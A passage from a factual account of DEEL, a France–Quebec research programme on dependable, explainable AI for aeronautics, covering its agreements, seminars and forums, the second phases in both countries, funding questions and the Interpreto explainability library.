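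In January 2022 Magali Vaissière, then IRT Saint Exupéry's president, said the branch had "complete operational autonomy" while keeping the institute close to its Quebec partners. The institute still listed Montreal among its sites. The branch's NeurIPS paper appeared later that year.

It is unclear whether the branch still operates. *DEEL, le programme en intelligence artificielle robuste et explicable*, IRT Saint Exupéry's announcement of the second phase, describes DEEL as a team based in Toulouse and Montreal, but "Montreal" could mean the universities there. The IID does not mention the branch in its closing account. Neither account gives the number of people who worked there, so we cannot tell how close it came to a hundred experts.

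### Reported results at the end of 2025

The IID reports more than 67 scientific publications from DEEL Québec, with over 1,000 citations in total, or about 15 each. The 80 publications that IRT Saint Exupéry reports for 2018–2023 may include some of these. Some of the research also had other backers. The 2023 paper on mutation testing, a way of checking tests by planting faults in a program, acknowledges Quebec's research fund and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research alongside DEEL.

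Training features more prominently in Quebec's accounts of the results than in the French ones. Seven people completed master's degrees, 24 completed doctorates and six completed postdoctoral fellowships. The IID presents them as a pool of specialists for Quebec's industry, but it does not say how many later worked for the four companies.

The researchers also held 40 of the online seminars that they shared with their French colleagues, known as Carrefours DEEL.

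The IID lists three practical applications from the work with companies: detecting how alert pilots are, predicting when aircraft need maintenance, and making aeronautical classification systems easier to interpret. The research on pilots' notices is probably an example of the last. The IID does not name the company behind each application or report that any has entered service or been certified. It says the second phase aims to turn the research into deployable solutions, which suggests that most of this work was not yet deployable.

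## Joint agreements and second phases, 2022–2026

DEEL France and DEEL Québec raised their own money and followed separate schedules. The agreements between them covered people, meetings and joint projects, and the partners did not announce a common research fund with any of these agreements.

### The agreement of January 2022

Only IRT Saint Exupéry, CRIAQ and IVADO signed the agreement of 6 March 2018. ANITI and the IID did not exist yet, although both later helped to run DEEL. On 13 January 2022 all five organisations announced a new collaboration agreement.

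IRT Saint Exupéry and its partners said the signing made an existing collaboration official. They planned to continue their joint work, make it easier for experts and knowledge to move between France and Quebec, and set up international "student pathways". They did not specify whether these pathways would be internships, joint degrees or something else.

The partners did not specify a budget, duration or target number of exchanges. In its account of the first phase, the IID counts degrees but not stays abroad, so it is hard to tell how much effect the agreement had.

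DEEL's April 2024 slides about Xplique, the explainability library, also reserve all rights to the five organisations together (DEEL, 2024). This suggests that they treated results as common property, although a notice on a slide is not an ownership contract. The notice on a January 2025 talk, *L'explicabilité dans le NLP* (Jourdan, 2025), leaves out the IID. This may just be an old template, because the IID helped to organise DEEL's public forum later that year.

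### The Alliance Aéro-IA France-Québec

The 2018 agreement's five-year term ended in March 2023. On 20 June 2023 the three original signatories and ANITI signed a successor on Quebec's stand at the Paris Air Show in Le Bourget. The new agreement created the Alliance Aéro-IA France-Québec. Sylvie Retailleau, the French minister for higher education and research, and Pierre Fitzgibbon, Quebec's economy minister, attended the signing.

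Many of the terms repeated those of 2018: joint projects, researcher exchanges, strategic studies, and shared courses and conferences. According to ANITI, the partners now also wanted to exchange master's and doctoral students and explain their results to the public. They would help each other's partner companies make contacts or set up units in France or Quebec.

The IID did not sign, most likely because its role was in DEEL and the Alliance covered a wider field, including data science, aerospace software and "frugal" AI, which uses few resources. DEEL was one of three projects that the partners listed as under way or in preparation.

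The second project, ENVIA, uses reinforcement learning in a simulator to develop automatic controls for aircraft such as airships and drones. Real air does not behave exactly like simulated air, so a controller that flies well in the simulator may fail outside. ANITI reported that ENVIA had theoretical guarantees for the transfer from simulator to real flight and outperformed the best conventional methods, but gave no figures. The project was older than the Alliance. IRT Saint Exupéry listed it as running at the end of 2022, with the LCA60T airship from the company Flying Whales as its test case.

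FOR, the third project, aims to build AI assistants that make organisations more productive. It was to apply DEEL's technology and knowledge beyond vehicles. Its goals also included a smaller environmental impact and national independence in digital technology.

ANITI named no Quebec participant in ENVIA or FOR, so DEEL is the only one of the three projects with clear evidence of research teams in both France and Quebec.

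### Seminars, a public forum and local cooperation

The two halves had their most regular contact through the Carrefours DEEL (*carrefour* means "crossroads"), their researchers' shared online seminars. The seminars began before the 2022 agreement, since IRT Saint Exupéry listed them on a slide from March 2021.

The partners describe the seminars as monthly, but the IID had counted 40 by the end of 2025, which is at most about eight a year. Either the researchers skipped some months or the IID did not count every session.

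The MobiliT.AI forum is the public counterpart, for researchers, manufacturers and safety specialists. From 2022 the organisers alternated between Quebec and Toulouse:

| Edition | Announced dates | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 17–19 May 2022 | Quebec City |
| Fourth | 30–31 May 2023 | Toulouse |
| Fifth | 28–29 May 2024 | Montreal |
| Sixth | 16–17 October 2025 | Toulouse |

The five organisations behind DEEL ran the forum together. For the fifth edition, the IID's *MobiliT.AI 2024* lists a sixth organiser, the airline association IATA, and ticket prices of $100 to $500.

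The sixth edition covered explainable AI, robotics and simulation, generative AI, and cybersecurity. IRT Saint Exupéry's *Mobilit.AI returns for its 6th edition on October 16–17, 2025, in Toulouse!* lists nine speakers, including some from Thales, the railway company SNCF and the electricity company EDF. None of the nine worked for a Quebec organisation. Quebec researchers may have presented posters or joined the round tables, but the main programme was largely French.

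One speaker, Thomas Fel, was a researcher at Harvard who had done his doctorate between SNCF, Brown University and DEEL. He did it under CIFRE, a French scheme in which a company employs a doctoral student. SNCF was therefore involved in DEEL beyond the certification group, but this does not show that it paid into the programme.

IRT Saint Exupéry credits DEEL with bringing the local authorities of Toulouse and Montreal closer together, with support from the Fonds franco-québécois pour la coopération décentralisée (FFQCD), a fund for cooperation between local authorities. The institute does not say how much the fund gave or whether any of the money paid for research.

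### The French second phase, 2024–2027

DEEL France began its second phase in January 2024, as the partners had announced at Le Bourget. The phase was planned to last four years. Grégory Flandin remained programme director, and Ana Gonzalez was the project manager.

IRT Saint Exupéry set the researchers three objectives: to produce internationally visible knowledge about reliable and explainable AI, to transfer it quickly to the industrial partners, and to publicise the scientific problems they had defined with those partners so that researchers elsewhere would also work on them. The third objective makes sense for a small programme, which cannot solve certification by itself.

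Most of the research continued the first phase's work on explainability, bias, uncertainty, robustness and reinforcement learning. The new field was "embeddability", or whether a model can run on the computer inside a vehicle, which has much less memory and power than the machines researchers use to train models. By 2025 IRT Saint Exupéry and its partners had added "Embeddable" to DEEL's description of its aims.

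The second phase also extended the earlier methods to text and to multimodal data, such as images combined with text. Fanny Jourdan of IRT Saint Exupéry gave the January 2025 talk on this subject, about finding biases in large language models. On 21 January 2026, the institute announced Interpreto, an open-source library for explaining such models.

*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of doing this. Attribution methods score each word's influence on an answer, for example by changing the input and measuring how the output changes. In one example, a model labels a sentence as joyful mainly because of the word "thrilled".

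To apply concept-based methods, the software records the model's internal activity as it processes many texts, finds recurring patterns, gives them readable labels and estimates how much each one affects the output. Poché and colleagues consider it uncommon for one library to cover all of these steps.

The models in the Interpreto library's online demonstration classify film reviews, emotions and news, or generate text, and none is a critical system. Poché and colleagues cite a separate industrial use of the library, but it is a tool for examining a model and does not provide the evidence an authority would need to approve one.

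The library came from the French side. Its 11 authors include researchers from IRT Saint Exupéry, Toulouse's IRIT laboratory and the engineering school CentraleSupélec, but nobody from a Quebec organisation.

### Who pays for the French phase

IRT Saint Exupéry did not give a budget when it announced the second phase. At the first phase's estimated rate of €5 million a year, four years would cost about €20 million, but the partners may have chosen to spend more or less.

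Part of the state's support now comes through a competition for AI research and training centres, which the state opened under its France 2030 investment plan on 15 June 2023, five days before the signing at Le Bourget. ANITI needed new funding at about the time DEEL's first phase ended, because its original €80 million was to last four years from 2019. According to ANR's *IA Cluster*, the first round was only for the four existing 3IA institutes, which were exempt from preselection. An international committee assessed their full applications.

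ANITI became one of these clusters. Poché and colleagues acknowledge France 2030 grants and describe DEEL and FOR as programmes of the ANITI cluster, run with IRT Saint Exupéry. DEEL's share of ANITI's new funding is not public.

It is also unclear whether Airbus, Continental and Scalian stayed in DEEL, or whether any company joined. IRT Saint Exupéry wrote that its industrial and academic partners had renewed their support, but did not name them. Interpreto has one author from Thales Avionics and one from Ampere, Renault's electric car company, so Thales and Renault were still working with the institute. That work may have been for FOR rather than DEEL, however, because the library came from both programmes.

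### The Quebec second phase, 2026–2031

DEEL Québec finished its first phase two years after DEEL France. The IID announced the next one on 8 January 2026, with four principal investigators:

| Area | Principal investigator | University |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Liam Paull | Université de Montréal |
| Interpretability | Dhanya Sridhar | Université de Montréal |
| Reliability | Foutse Khomh | Polytechnique Montréal |
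| Agency | Audrey Durand | Université Laval |

The IID names "Liam Paul", almost certainly Liam Paull, a robotics researcher at Université de Montréal. It does not define "agency", which probably refers to AI systems that choose and carry out actions themselves. That would overlap with the French work on reinforcement learning.

Leadership has shifted towards Montreal. François Laviolette led the first phase's science from Université Laval, but three of the four new investigators work in Montreal. McGill and UQAM, which took part in the first phase, have no principal investigator, although their researchers could still join individual projects.

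The investigators also plan interdisciplinary projects across the four areas. These will use foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and will address privacy and cybersecurity. Privacy was already one of Laviolette's aims in 2020.

The IID did not announce a budget, a funder or any participating companies. It did not say whether the four first-phase companies, Thales, CAE, Bombardier and Bell, would continue. The federal grant that almost certainly supported the first phase ended on 30 January 2026, so the second phase needs new funding. The second phase has named investigators and fixed dates, so planning appears to have been well advanced, but its funding is unconfirmed.

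### The programme in December 2026

DEEL France's second phase has about a year left. In January 2026 IRT Saint Exupéry still described DEEL as an initiative it was leading, alongside FOR. The programme's latest clear result is the conference version of the Interpreto paper, which Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2026) published in July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

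The institute also continues to work on embedded AI. On 4 November, IRT Saint Exupéry announced a workshop with the French research organisation CEA, in Toulouse on 10 December, on using ONNX in critical systems. ONNX is an open format for moving trained models between software tools. The topic is close to DEEL's work on embeddability, but the institute did not present the workshop as a DEEL event.

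There is less sign of activity between the two halves. The institute's news from March to early November 2026 does not mention a seventh MobiliT.AI forum. If the organisers kept to the usual rotation, the next one would be in Quebec, and CRIAQ or the IID might announce it first. Nearly 17 months also passed between the fifth and sixth editions, so the gap is not conclusive.

The partners have not announced what will follow the French phase after 2027. State support for the IRTs was under discussion in July 2025, when staff from the government's investment secretariat took part in a meeting on the institutes' role in France 2030. IRT Saint Exupéry reported that the meeting highlighted the IRTs' importance for technological sovereignty and industrial performance, but did not report a funding decision.

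This decision also matters for Quebec. If DEEL France ends in December 2027 without a successor, DEEL Québec will have no French counterpart for the rest of its second phase, which is due to run until 2031.
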